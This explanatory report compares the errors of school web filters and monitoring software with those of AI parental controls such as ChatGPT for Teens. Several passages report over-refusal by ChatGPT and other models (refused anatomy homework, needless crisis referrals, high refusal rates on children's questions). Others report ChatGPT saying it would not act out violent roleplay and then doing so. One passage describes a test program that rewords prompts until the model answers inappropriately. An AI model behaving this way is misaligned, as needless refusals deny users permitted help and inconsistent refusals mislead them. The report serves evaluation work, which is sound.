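Going from the loosest setting to the strictest multiplied the blocking of health pages by 17, to 24 percent, but raised the blocking of pornography by only four percentage points. For health pages, the setting mattered far more than the product, since every product blocked between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of them at the loosest setting. The products differed more on pornography, blocking between 84 and 90 percent of it at that setting, a wider gap than the four points between the loosest and strictest settings. A parent who wanted to block more pornography might therefore have gained more by switching products than by tightening the settings.

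Strictness probably helped so little because the stricter settings blocked more categories, such as drugs and weapons, rather than applying a stricter test for pornography. A pornographic page that the vendor had never found would stay open however many categories the school chose. Each added category also brought its own mistakes. At the strictest level, the filters blocked 10 percent of the results for "diabetes" and nearly 14 percent of those for diabetes diets, although the health category was not blocked.

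The counts of pages make it possible to work out what the extra strictness cost:

extra health pages blocked = 2,467 × (24% − 1.4%) ≈ 558

extra pornographic pages blocked = 516 × (91% − 87%) ≈ 21

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest blocked about 27 more health pages for each additional pornographic page blocked. The published percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 21 to 37. Most of the additional health pages were blocked between the intermediate and strictest settings. The ratio was about 6 to 1 from the loosest setting to the intermediate one and about 90 to 1 from there to the strictest, although the last figure is very rough because it is based on only about five pornographic pages.

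The ratio also depends on the mix of pages in the test, which had almost five health pages for every pornographic one. With equal numbers of each, the overall ratio would have been about 6 to 1. Counting only these two kinds of page, pornography's share of what the filters blocked fell from 93 percent at the loosest setting to 44 percent at the strictest, and the rest was health information.

### How much harm the errors did

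Richardson and colleagues concluded that at the loosest setting, filters were only a minor obstacle to finding health information in general. Bad spelling and poor search skills were bigger obstacles. Heins and colleagues objected that some of the blocked pages might have held information unavailable elsewhere, and that a low error rate still adds up to thousands of pages across the whole web. The study can't settle the first objection because Richardson's team didn't check whether a teenager could have found the same facts on an unblocked page.

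The average also doesn't show which pages were blocked. Pages wrongly blocked at the loosest setting included one on sexually transmitted diseases from a US government health institute and a sex education site run by Columbia University. The intermediate setting wrongly blocked a directory of suicide hotlines. For a teenager searching for "safe sex", the loosest setting would have blocked about one result in ten, compared with hardly any for a teenager looking up diabetes. The strictest setting would have blocked half or more of the "safe sex" results, and Richardson told HealthDay that at such rates the filter begins to block access completely.

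Different filters also blocked different pages. At the loosest setting, 5 percent of the health pages were blocked by at least one product, compared with an average of 1.4 percent per product. At the strictest setting, the figures were 63 and 24 percent. For harmless results on "safe sex", the share blocked by at least one product was 33 percent at the loosest setting and 91 percent at the strictest. These cumulative figures matter to a clinic that wants every school to be able to open its website, but no student faced all the filters at once. Heins and colleagues criticised one commentary for presenting the 63 and 91 percent as if they described filtering in general.

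A model based on 12 teenagers may also not represent how most teenagers search, and the team didn't rate the quality of the health pages. The 87 percent in the Michigan study may be somewhat high, because the team gathered pages through search engines and filter vendors used similar methods to compile their lists. When Benjamin Edelman, an expert witness in the CIPA trial, searched Google for pornography, four filters blocked 86 percent of the first hundred results but only 79 percent of results 701 to 795.

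### Later tests of filters

In 2003, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Online Policy Group, two organisations critical of filtering, tested two filters on topics from the school curricula of three American states. Their searches returned nearly a million pages, including duplicates, and they judged random samples of about 300. N2H2's filter, Bess, blocked more than 31,000 pages. According to the reviewers, about 1 percent of these met CIPA's definitions, but Bess had categorised 70 percent of the blocked pages correctly under N2H2's own rules. The other filter, SurfControl, misclassified 55 to 66 percent of the pages it blocked.

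The 1 percent figure is low partly because searches on school subjects return very little pornography for a filter to block correctly. The school had also probably switched on categories that CIPA doesn't require. The reviewers found pornographic pages that the filters hadn't blocked, but Heins and colleagues report no rate for these.

Consumer Reports, which tests products for American shoppers, tried 11 filters in 2005, setting them up as a parent might for a 12- to 15-year-old. The filters blocked pornography better than in earlier years but did poorly on sites promoting hatred, illegal drugs or violence. The products that blocked the most pornography also tended to block the most sites on health, sex education and politics. Kidsnet did worst, blocking 73 percent of the useful sites in the test. The testers had picked those sites to be hard to tell apart from objectionable ones, so a child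 would have run into fewer errors in ordinary browsing.

Newer products still vary widely. The European Commission tested 26 filters for home computers when Windows Vista was current, and all of them missed more than 20 percent of the harmful material, according to iTnews' *Vista proven an effective net filter by EC tests*. In 2025, *To Block Or Not To Block?* tested home routers, filtering services and software by visiting a large set of domains through them. Some systems failed to block up to 96 percent of the sensitive domains, while others blocked appropriate ones. On Netgear's routers, a third of the domains blocked by the "Adult" setting were accessible under the supposedly stricter "Child" setting. A parent could not have known this without testing the settings.

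Filters can do well on an easier test. To earn a certificate from the testing firm AV-Comparatives, a product must block at least 95 percent of pornographic sites and no child-friendly sites. Two of the four products that vendors submitted in 2026 passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026). But child-friendly sites are the easiest to leave open, so a filter that blocked every page about contraception might still have earned a certificate, depending on which sites the testers chose.

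### ChatGPT's first parental controls

The nearest AI equivalent to these tests came from the University of Texas at Austin in January 2026. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) covered seven kinds of risk: physical harm, pornography, invasion of privacy, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malicious software. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote opening questions in a child's voice. A program sent each question to OpenAI's model and kept rewording it until the model gave an inappropriate answer or 15 attempts had failed. People then typed a selection of the prompts into the ordinary ChatGPT website from a child's account, while the team watched the linked parent's inbox.

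The team measured how often a session triggered a parent alert, how often ChatGPT gave an inappropriate answer, how often it refused or heavily censored a harmless question, and how often it showed a warning or offered a safer answer. Inappropriate answers were rare, even though the program had tuned the prompts to produce them. Most involved health advice or mildly sexual material. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did somewhat worse.

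Parents received some alerts about physical harm, fewer about pornography and health, and none about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malicious software. In one session, a simulated child aged 10 to 12 asked about making a large firecracker, and the alert arrived four minutes later. The missing alerts are weak evidence of a malfunction, because OpenAI had announced alerts only for signs of self-harm. But a parent who took the lack of alerts to mean that nothing worrying had happened would have been mistaken.

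ChatGPT also refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Ersoz and colleagues describe such refusals as common but give few exact rates. They happened most often when a question contained words associated with a forbidden category, much as early web filters wrongly blocked pages that contained certain keywords. ChatGPT did not tell parents about these refusals, so they had no reason to loosen a setting or help with the homework.

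The study has serious limits. No child development specialist checked whether the machine-written prompts resembled what children type. GPT-5, another ChatGPT model, judged most of the answers, and people checked a tenth of those it passed and all of those it faulted. The study reports no comparison with an ordinary account, so the refusals may have come from ChatGPT's general rules rather than its parental controls. OpenAI has since replaced the product the team tested. The study is therefore better evidence that both errors occurred than of how often they occur now.

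Two other organisations tested the same generation of controls. Zhu tested them for the Family Online Safety Institute in November 2025, using a simulated teenager's account. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports weaknesses in age assurance, delays before the controls took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases inside the chat. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers and found that it became less safe in long conversations. Common Sense Media (2025), working with researchers from Stanford Medicine, found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

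### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after its launch

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how quickly parent alerts would arrive and how often they would fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested teenage accounts with a set of prompts in July and early August. It repeated the prompts between 25 August and 28 September, bringing the total across both rounds to more than 4,000.

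Before testing, three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis hotline or similar help. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on the accounts of 13-year-olds.

| What the answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
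| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six answers, which might be chance, since ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time. Some changes on single topics are too large to be chance. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent on depression, rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use, and fell from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Almost every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13 percent did afterwards.

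It is unclear whether teen mode caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model over the summer. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped to separate the two explanations. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed.

Clinicians judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound, and some of it better than before, so dangerous answers were not the main problem. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories and told her to see a doctor about her symptoms. It refused all the romantic and sexual roleplay that testers explicitly asked for, but it sometimes said it would not act out a violent scene and then did so. Its answers were about half as long as before, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on the same prompts.

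ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists had judged that none of the 30 called for them. A teenager who sees the same advice under every answer may stop reading it. Such errors have little weight in the institute's rating of "Unacceptable Risk" because the rating is based on the severity and likelihood of each harm, not on an average of the results.

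Other parts of teen mode changed less than OpenAI's announcement suggested. On 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, ChatGPT's answers were mostly the same as before, and it still talked about its favourite colour and its interests. The new homework reminder appeared in 91 percent of runs with study mode off, but ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time, up from about 80 percent before the launch.

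### What the alert tests can show

The experiment in which newly linked accounts produced no parent alerts was separate from these tests. The institute invented four teenagers for it, two with eating disorders, one who was suicidal and one who harmed herself. Testers played each teenager on several free accounts, in conversations of different lengths, the shortest under five minutes.

Alerts did arrive for two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, testers used one account to send 541 prompts that called for crisis help, and the parent received two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other came three days after it. After the launch, testers used the other account to send 251 such prompts, and the parent again received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither alert included the time of the conversation.

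The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is. That would be a major flaw, because a teenager in crisis for the first time would have no such history. But history wasn't the only difference between the accounts, since those that sent no alerts were free and the others were paid. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. Some of the accounts that sent no alerts had not been linked that long, but others had, so the delay doesn't explain every missing alert.

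Dividing the two alerts by the 251 prompts also doesn't give a detection rate, because a parent needs only one warning about a crisis and OpenAI may deliberately avoid sending repeat alerts. A better test would use many accounts with an ordinary history of homework and games, disclose one crisis on each, and count how many parents were alerted. It would also need a second group of accounts, used to discuss upsetting but harmless subjects, to measure false alarms, which the institute's experiment could not do.

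People can also disagree about which outcome is right. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and the experiment counted the missing alert to her parent as a failure, although a real alert might have put her in more danger.

The institute also tested age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and summer camp, and even gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode in that time, although stating an age is about the clearest evidence a user could give. The test was too short and covered too few accounts to estimate how often age prediction misses minors.

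### Telling a model that the user is young

Benchmarks put the same set of tasks to many AI models. Unlike tests of a single product, they can isolate how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told the user's age. The largest one on teenagers is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios about suicide risk, medical advice, dependence on the chatbot and similar subjects. The team expanded these into 983 versions in which the teenager reveals more or less, accepts or declines help, or argues when the chatbot refuses a request. One AI model played the teenager and another graded the answers on 22 criteria. The team ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

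In half of the conversations, the chatbot was first told that the user was between 13 and 17 and instructed to put safety first, avoid encouraging dependence and point to outside help. This instruction was based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s. The overall failure rate was 43.3 percent without it and 24.9 percent with it, but the effect varied widely between criteria.

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
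|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing an indirect sign of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction worked best on behaviour it named. It didn't improve responses to suicide risk that the teenager only hinted at, and the rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75 percent. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots record before answering and found that identifying a risk helped little by itself. When the reasoning identified a risk but didn't include a plan for every required step, the chatbots failed 58 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when it missed the risk. When the plan included every required step, the failure rate was 14 percent.

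Failures also rose when the simulated teenager argued. Pushback raised the failure rate for diagnosing mental health conditions by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and by 9.9 points with it. The instruction made a bigger difference when the teenager turned down outside help. These refusals raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it.

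These rates look higher than the failure rate a teenager would see in one conversation, because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario. Among individual versions in which the chatbot had offered outside help, failure rates were 20 to 24 percent without the instruction and about 13 percent with it. The AI grader usually agreed with clinicians about whether a criterion applied, but it agreed only moderately on the quality of the answers, and the team could check it on just 58 of them.

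The choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the instruction. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the best chatbot did better without it than the average one did with it. In the Michigan study, by contrast, all the filters blocked health pages at similar rates on their loosest settings. But SAFE-Teen tested models through the interfaces that software developers use. ChatGPT for Teens adds its own instructions and detectors, so its results could be better or worse.

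Indicating the user's age had an even larger effect on answers to younger children's questions. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models, most of them small. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Hints in the question, such as a mention of a school friend, raised scores by 0.89 points on average. One sentence telling the model that it was talking to a child of that age raised scores by 1.67 points, and every model then scored above 3.8.

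Part of this gain comes from the study's design. The judge scored every answer as if a child would read it, so answers reasonably written for an adult lost points for adult language. But a child whose account a company has mistaken for an adult's would also receive answers written for an adult. The models could adapt their answers well when given the user's age, so an error in age assurance would deprive that child of more suitable answers that the models could have provided.

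In most crisis answers, ChatGPT now advises the user to talk to a trusted adult. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 answers to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. About a quarter recommended an unsuitable family member, and fewer than a third clearly suggested an adult outside the situation.

### Refusals and questions about health

Models can also fail children by refusing to help. In the benchmark for 7- to 11-year-olds, the judge found that 25 percent of answers were refusals without adequate guidance when nothing indicated the user's age. For questions about self-harm and mental health, Arif and colleagues reported a figure of 83.8 percent.

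Tests of CR4T, the prototype that rewrites refusals, support the same conclusion. An and colleagues put 513 prompts to four freely available models and got 237 refusals and only 25 unsafe answers. Rewriting only the faulty answers left 77 refusals and 8 unsafe answers. Rewriting every answer worked less well, leaving 187 refusals and 15 unsafe answers, and made two of the models refuse more often than before.

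Nearly all of the prompts came from safety tests that include dangerous requests, and only 20 were ordinary questions added for comparison. In many of the 237 refusals, the model was therefore right to withhold something, even if its reply could have been kinder or more useful. So these results don't show that models overblock nine times as often as they underblock. The four models differed widely. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 18.5 percent of the prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refused 0.4 percent and gave unsafe answers to 0.8 percent, so a model can evidently do well on both measures, at least on these prompts.

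These tests give no figures for how often a teen mode refuses or cuts short harmless questions about contraception, safe sex or being gay, the subjects on which web filters did worst. The Youth AI Safety Institute found ChatGPT's advice on puberty and coming out "generally age-appropriate" but gave no rates. Ersoz and colleagues recorded an earlier version of the product refusing to help with anatomy homework, which is a reason to look more closely.

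Researchers could repeat the Michigan study on an assistant by asking the same health questions from an adult's account and a teenager's, then comparing what each answer left out. They would first have to agree on what a good answer contains. In one of the institute's tests, a girl asked why she had started her period at 13. ChatGPT correctly told her that timing varies and that a doctor could check whether anything was unusual, then offered to explain whether her age was in the normal range. The institute marked the offer as a fault because it might make seeing a doctor feel optional, but a school nurse might well have considered it the most helpful part of the answer.

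## Block logs and alert records from schools

School records cover the settings that districts used and the pages that students tried to open during ordinary work, unlike controlled tests. American school districts are public bodies, so journalists and campaigners can request these records under state law, although many districts refuse. Some records are logs of blocked pages, and others are alerts from software that monitors what students write and search for. These alerts are the closest precedent for the parent alerts that ChatGPT and Meta AI now send.

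### What 16 districts blocked

One of the largest collections of block logs comes from *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a 2024 investigation by The Markup, an American technology news organisation. Reporters asked 26 districts in 14 states which sites their filters had blocked, usually over the previous 30 days. Ten districts refused, nine of them on cybersecurity grounds. Of the 16 that supplied records, eight named the blocked sites and eight gave only categories. The reporters started with the 15 districts that banned the most books in the 2022–23 school year, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*, so the sample may not resemble American schools in general.

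The 16 districts' filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. This total includes ads and images on pages that otherwise opened, which students may not have noticed. In the 13 districts that supplied categories, games and social media came up most often. All 13 blocked some pages labelled as porn or nudity, but these labels reached the top 20 categories only in Palm Beach County and Seattle. Most of the blocking went beyond what CIPA requires. Pornography's low ranking doesn't prove that the filters were unnecessary, because students who know about a filter have little reason to look for pornography on a school laptop.

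In the Rockwood school district, near St. Louis, a filter called ContentKeeper blocked almost 50 sites for LGBTQ people under its "human sexuality" category, though none of them hosted pornographic images. Middle school students couldn't open the site of the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ people, even though one of their teachers had its poster on her wall. They could still open sites from two groups that publish anti-LGBTQ material. The district had chosen to block that category, and ContentKeeper had sorted the blocked sites correctly by its own rules, so a more accurate classifier would have made no difference.

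Rockwood's chief information officer, Bob Deneau, said his department asks whether a category has an educational purpose. The district blocks first and opens a site only if someone makes a compelling case. It opened the Trevor Project to high school students after individual requests. But districts often choose which categories to block without knowing what they contain, because vendors still treat their lists as trade secrets. A category's name can also be misleading. Securly, a filter used in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category that contains sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy sites but not pornography. Seattle uses Securly and leaves that category open.

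Securly told The Markup that the category helps schools avoid overblocking, since they can allow those sites for suitable age groups. Impero, which sells ContentKeeper, did not respond. Two other vendors, iboss and Lightspeed, had removed similar categories after an American Civil Liberties Union campaign that began in 2011.

Eight of the 13 districts blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion". Fort Worth was not among them, but a student there who was researching abortion access for a school club still kept meeting blocked pages, and ended up reading on her phone and typing notes into her school computer. Over the two days of records that Fort Worth released, its filter blocked education sites about 3,800 times and news sites 648 times. Forsyth County, in Georgia, has fairly narrow settings, with no category for LGBTQ sites, and tries to stay out of disputes over such content,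 but its filter still blocked a physics lesson and several videos about Picasso.

Manatee County, in Florida, blocked one of the broadest ranges of sites, including dictionaries and Google Scholar. Its chief technology officer, Scott Hansen, said many of these sites were open to students and blocked only for guests on the network, such as visiting teams. The logs don't show whether a request came from a student or a guest. The reporters checked with districts and students before describing a site as blocked for students, but their 1.9 billion figure includes every block, whoever made the request.

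Hansen also said that filters now categorise the web well and that few teachers ask him to unblock anything. The small number of requests is weak evidence that teachers and students are satisfied. Ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal against a block, three let them ask through a teacher, and three accepted requests from students directly.

### Two filters in Albuquerque

Albuquerque's public schools released much more detail. WIRED's *Inside America’s School Internet Censorship Machine*, published in December 2023, drew on requests to 17 districts but focused on Albuquerque, whose logs ran from January 2022 to August 2023. Even reporters with the full logs found it hard to count blocks. The first version of the article, quoted by beSpacific under the same title, described more than 117 million records of censorship. WIRED later cut the figure to nearly 13.6 million and corrected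 several other claims after one of the vendors, Blocksi, responded.

The district used the GoGuardian filter for most of the period and switched to another, Blocksi, from the end of May to the middle of August 2023. GoGuardian blocked an average of 4,335 requests a day, and Blocksi blocked more than 137,000. At those rates, about four-fifths of the blocks in the logs came from Blocksi's less than three months of use, most of which was summer holiday. The blocks also included advertisements, pop-ups and spam, and the two filters had different settings, so Blocksi didn't necessarily make 32 times as many mistakes.

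More than 57 percent of Blocksi's blocks matched keywords or sites that a district employee had added to the filter. One keyword, "assault", stopped students from opening news articles at least 90 times and apparently kept a seventh grader from reading about the history of the Pueblo people. Other blocks came from Blocksi's 79 ready-made categories. The district had switched on "alternative beliefs", which covered pages about Greek gods, and "advocacy organizations", which covered Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International.

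Blocksi's chief executive, Fuad Bahou, said the filter blocks nothing until a district configures it, and that he would not recommend a keyword like "assault". GoGuardian said it does not block legitimate educational, LGBTQ or reproductive health sites by default, and referred questions about particular blocks to the district. Shellmarie Harris, the district's director of educational technology, said hundreds of thousands of new sites appear every day and her staff can't vet them all. She also said the district tries to limit filtering and lets students ask for pages to be unblocked, but several students told WIRED they wouldn't feel comfortable asking.

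Sometimes nobody could say who or what had caused a block. GoGuardian uses machine learning to classify pages by context, yet it blocked a tenth grader's one-word search for "gay". Harris said the word alone shouldn't have triggered a block. She tried the search herself and guessed that the filter had blocked the results page under the district's rule on alcohol because the page listed some local gay bars. GoGuardian also blocked an eighth grader's search for "suicide prevention". District staff, individual teachers and, outside school hours, parents could all add restrictions, so a student whose search was blocked might not know whom to ask.

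### How often filters interrupt schoolwork

For *Out of Step*, Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,316 high school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents in the summer of 2024. They work for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which campaigns for digital rights. Among respondents whose schools used filters, 71 percent of teachers and 68 percent of students said a filter had blocked students from something they needed for an assignment during the past school year.

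The student figure is more informative because students answered for themselves, while a teacher could say yes if it had happened to any student in any class. According to the slides published with the survey, CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), 23 percent of students said it had happened six or more times, 23 percent three to five times, and 22 percent once or twice. So the filter interrupted schoolwork at most twice a year for about half of students. The survey didn't measure how long the interruptions lasted or whether students found what they needed elsewhere.

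One block can disrupt a whole class. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* describes a Spanish teacher in California who had planned a lesson around links to Telemundo, a Spanish-language broadcaster. The school's filter blocked the entire site, and the teacher had to improvise for the rest of a 90-minute class. Blocks probably matter most to students with no other way to get online. In CDT's 2023 survey, 62 percent of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters can make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50 percent in schools with less poverty.

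Some parents want schools to block more than the law requires. Thirty-two percent of parents thought schools should block LGBTQ content, compared with 17 percent of students. Twenty-eight percent of teachers said their schools did block it. But only 15 percent of parents said their child's school had ever asked for their views on what to block.

### What a block log leaves out

None of these records gives a false positive rate, because a list of blocks doesn't include the pages that opened. Suppose filters at two schools each wrongly block 500 requests in a day. If students at one school make 5,000 harmless requests and students at the other make 500,000, the false positive rates are 10 percent and 0.1 percent, but the two block logs could look identical.

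A random sample of blocks would make precision easier to estimate, but neither The Markup nor WIRED reports having drawn one. The Markup concentrated on blocked sites that could matter to students' education, health or safety. That is a sensible way to find serious mistakes, but it can't show how common they are. Block logs also can't measure underblocking, because a pornographic page that the filter fails to recognise leaves no entry.

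The logs also leave out what students never tried to open on a school device. A senior in Albuquerque said many students at her school had stopped using their school laptops and brought their own from home. A Rockwood student used her phone to find pages the school blocked, then emailed the files to herself. When students stop using a filtered device, the number of blocks falls, so a filter that badly frustrates them could have a shorter log than one they barely notice.

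### GoGuardian's flags

Many schools also use software that reports students' online activity to staff, whether or not it blocks anything. In the 2024 survey, 88 percent of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity in some way.

In *GoGuardian*, Maass, Barnett and Kelley reviewed such reports for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes this kind of surveillance. They requested records from 27 districts, and eight supplied data. GoGuardian's basic feature, Flagged Activity, searches the text and underlying code of every page a student visits for keywords on a list. It flagged a National Archives page showing the US Constitution because the code, which students don't see, included the titles of books about Nazi Germany and Bloody Sunday in Selma. In one Texas district, the word "colon" produced more than 900 flags in about two months, including some for pages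 about punctuation.

In Imperial, a California district with about 4,400 students, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 page visits in six days, or about two per student. More than 1,000 were searches for video games that the school's filter had not blocked. A little over 100 were clearly drug-related searches, some of them about the dangers of drugs. The only direct reference to suicide was the title of a rap song, and none of the flags revealed a student in crisis.

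GoGuardian concedes on its help pages that the feature produces "innocuous noise". In early 2023 the company told Maass and colleagues that it had recently limited its keyword list to terms connected with CIPA's requirements and removed LGBTQ terms. They then requested new records and saw little improvement, partly because "sex" was still on the list and appears on many pages about sexual orientation.

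A newer feature, Smart Alerts, uses machine learning and sends an alert when its confidence that a page is explicit is at least 50 percent. If those confidence scores were accurate, at least half of the alerts should have been correct. But among the dozens of "explicit" alerts from one Texas district, Maass and colleagues found only two that seemed correct. The mistakes included an online calculator and a search for advice on how to stop thumb-sucking. This is a small sample from one district, but it is a reason to distrust a vendor's confidence score until someone has checked it against real outcomes.

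The software did better on self-harm. Smart Alerts picked out a few students searching for information about suicide. Beacon, GoGuardian's separate product for suicide risk, produced a couple of dozen alerts in a Florida district, most of them after searches with plainly suicidal wording. Maass and colleagues suggest that such phrases are unusually specific, whereas "sex" or "hot" can appear anywhere. But Beacon also reported one student as actively planning suicide after a crossword site offered "noose" as a synonym for a western necktie. The records don't include students who were in danger but never typed an obvious phrase.

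### Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas

In November 2023 the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle, which scans students' school files, emails and messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. Within weeks the superintendent apologised to staff, who had too little training to handle the number of alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

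*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of the district's records. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class for nudity and automatically deleted the pictures from the students' accounts. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, one student worked out that the flagged image was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The district said it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

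These figures put precision at a little over one-third, far better than the 8 percent in the earlier invented example of a self-harm detector, but Gaggle looks for many things besides acute danger. When Budington, in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, asked the district for evidence of the software's accuracy, the district replied that Gaggle sorts alerts into two levels. "Questionable content" includes cyberbullying and violent stories, while a "possible student situation" means an imminent threat to the student or someone else. The two-thirds figure covers both levels. Officials told the Associated Press that the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, at most about one alert in twelve concerned an imminent threat, which is close to the 8 percent in the invented example.

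Nobody has measured how many students in danger Gaggle missed. Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that Gaggle failed to detect the test messages about self-harm that student journalists in Lawrence wrote. The district told Budington that it had no audits of the software's accuracy or bias, only a count of alerts. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a cheaper competitor.

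Gaggle declined to answer Budington's questions fully, citing its intellectual property, and pointed to a survey in which 95 percent of its users said it helped keep students safe. In the same survey, users of such products reported that the software had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. In a district of 10,000 students, that would be 50 suicides prevented, many times the number that would normally occur there without monitoring. Staff were probably counting every student they had worried about.

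### What happened after the alerts

Some alerts seem to have helped children. Gaggle described a case in Michigan in which it stopped a sexual predator's explicit videos from reaching an 11-year-old. In Vancouver, Washington, a school counsellor said that even false alarms gave her a chance to get to know students she hadn't met. But reporters from the Associated Press and the Seattle Times found no independent research showing that the technology makes students safer (*Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*).

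Figures for Vancouver in the same reporters' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* also suggest that false alarms cluster among certain students. Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10 percent of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, and one student there had been called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

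An alert's effect depends heavily on who receives it. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health examinations. Some of those may have saved a life, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye said many children remember such an examination as traumatic. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she made about killing Mexicans, and she spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

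Only a quarter of 1,300 Gaggle incidents in Minneapolis happened during school hours, according to IAPP's *Student monitoring program raises surveillance questions* (2021). When CDT asked teachers at schools with monitoring who receives alerts after hours, 23 percent named the police or another public safety agency and 27 percent didn't know. ChatGPT's alerts go to a parent, who is more likely to be nearby in the evening, and they are less likely to lead to an arrest. But a parent can also be the wrong person to tell. In CDT's survey, 12 percent of students said monitoring had revealed them or a schoolmate to be LGBTQ without their consent, down from 19 percent a year earlier.

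### What OpenAI publishes

Much less is known about how AI controls perform in everyday use. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (7 October 2026) reported "early progress" on ChatGPT for Teens. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' report, adds that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many of those teenagers might have stopped anyway.

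OpenAI had said in July that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). Those categories would cover most uses of ChatGPT by people of any age. All these figures measure use, and none shows how many requests from teenagers ChatGPT refused, how many accounts were in teen mode or how many alerts went to parents.

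OpenAI has released one figure that would help to interpret a count of alerts. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Engadget estimated that roughly 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. At the same rate, about 150,000 of them would have such conversations each week, though the true rate for teenagers could be higher or lower. Interpreting a count of alerts would also require knowing how many teenagers have linked accounts.

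OpenAI could also use its records to settle its dispute with the Youth AI Safety Institute over why testers received no alerts on newly linked accounts. It could publish how long alerts usually take to reach parents and how many flagged conversations its reviewers decide not to report.

Outsiders can't get this information because public records laws don't apply to a private company. It would also be harder to collect than a school's. In Lawrence, the officials who received the alerts could read what the student had written and record whether it was a real problem. Parents who receive a ChatGPT alert can't read the conversation, and OpenAI won't learn the outcome unless the parents report it.

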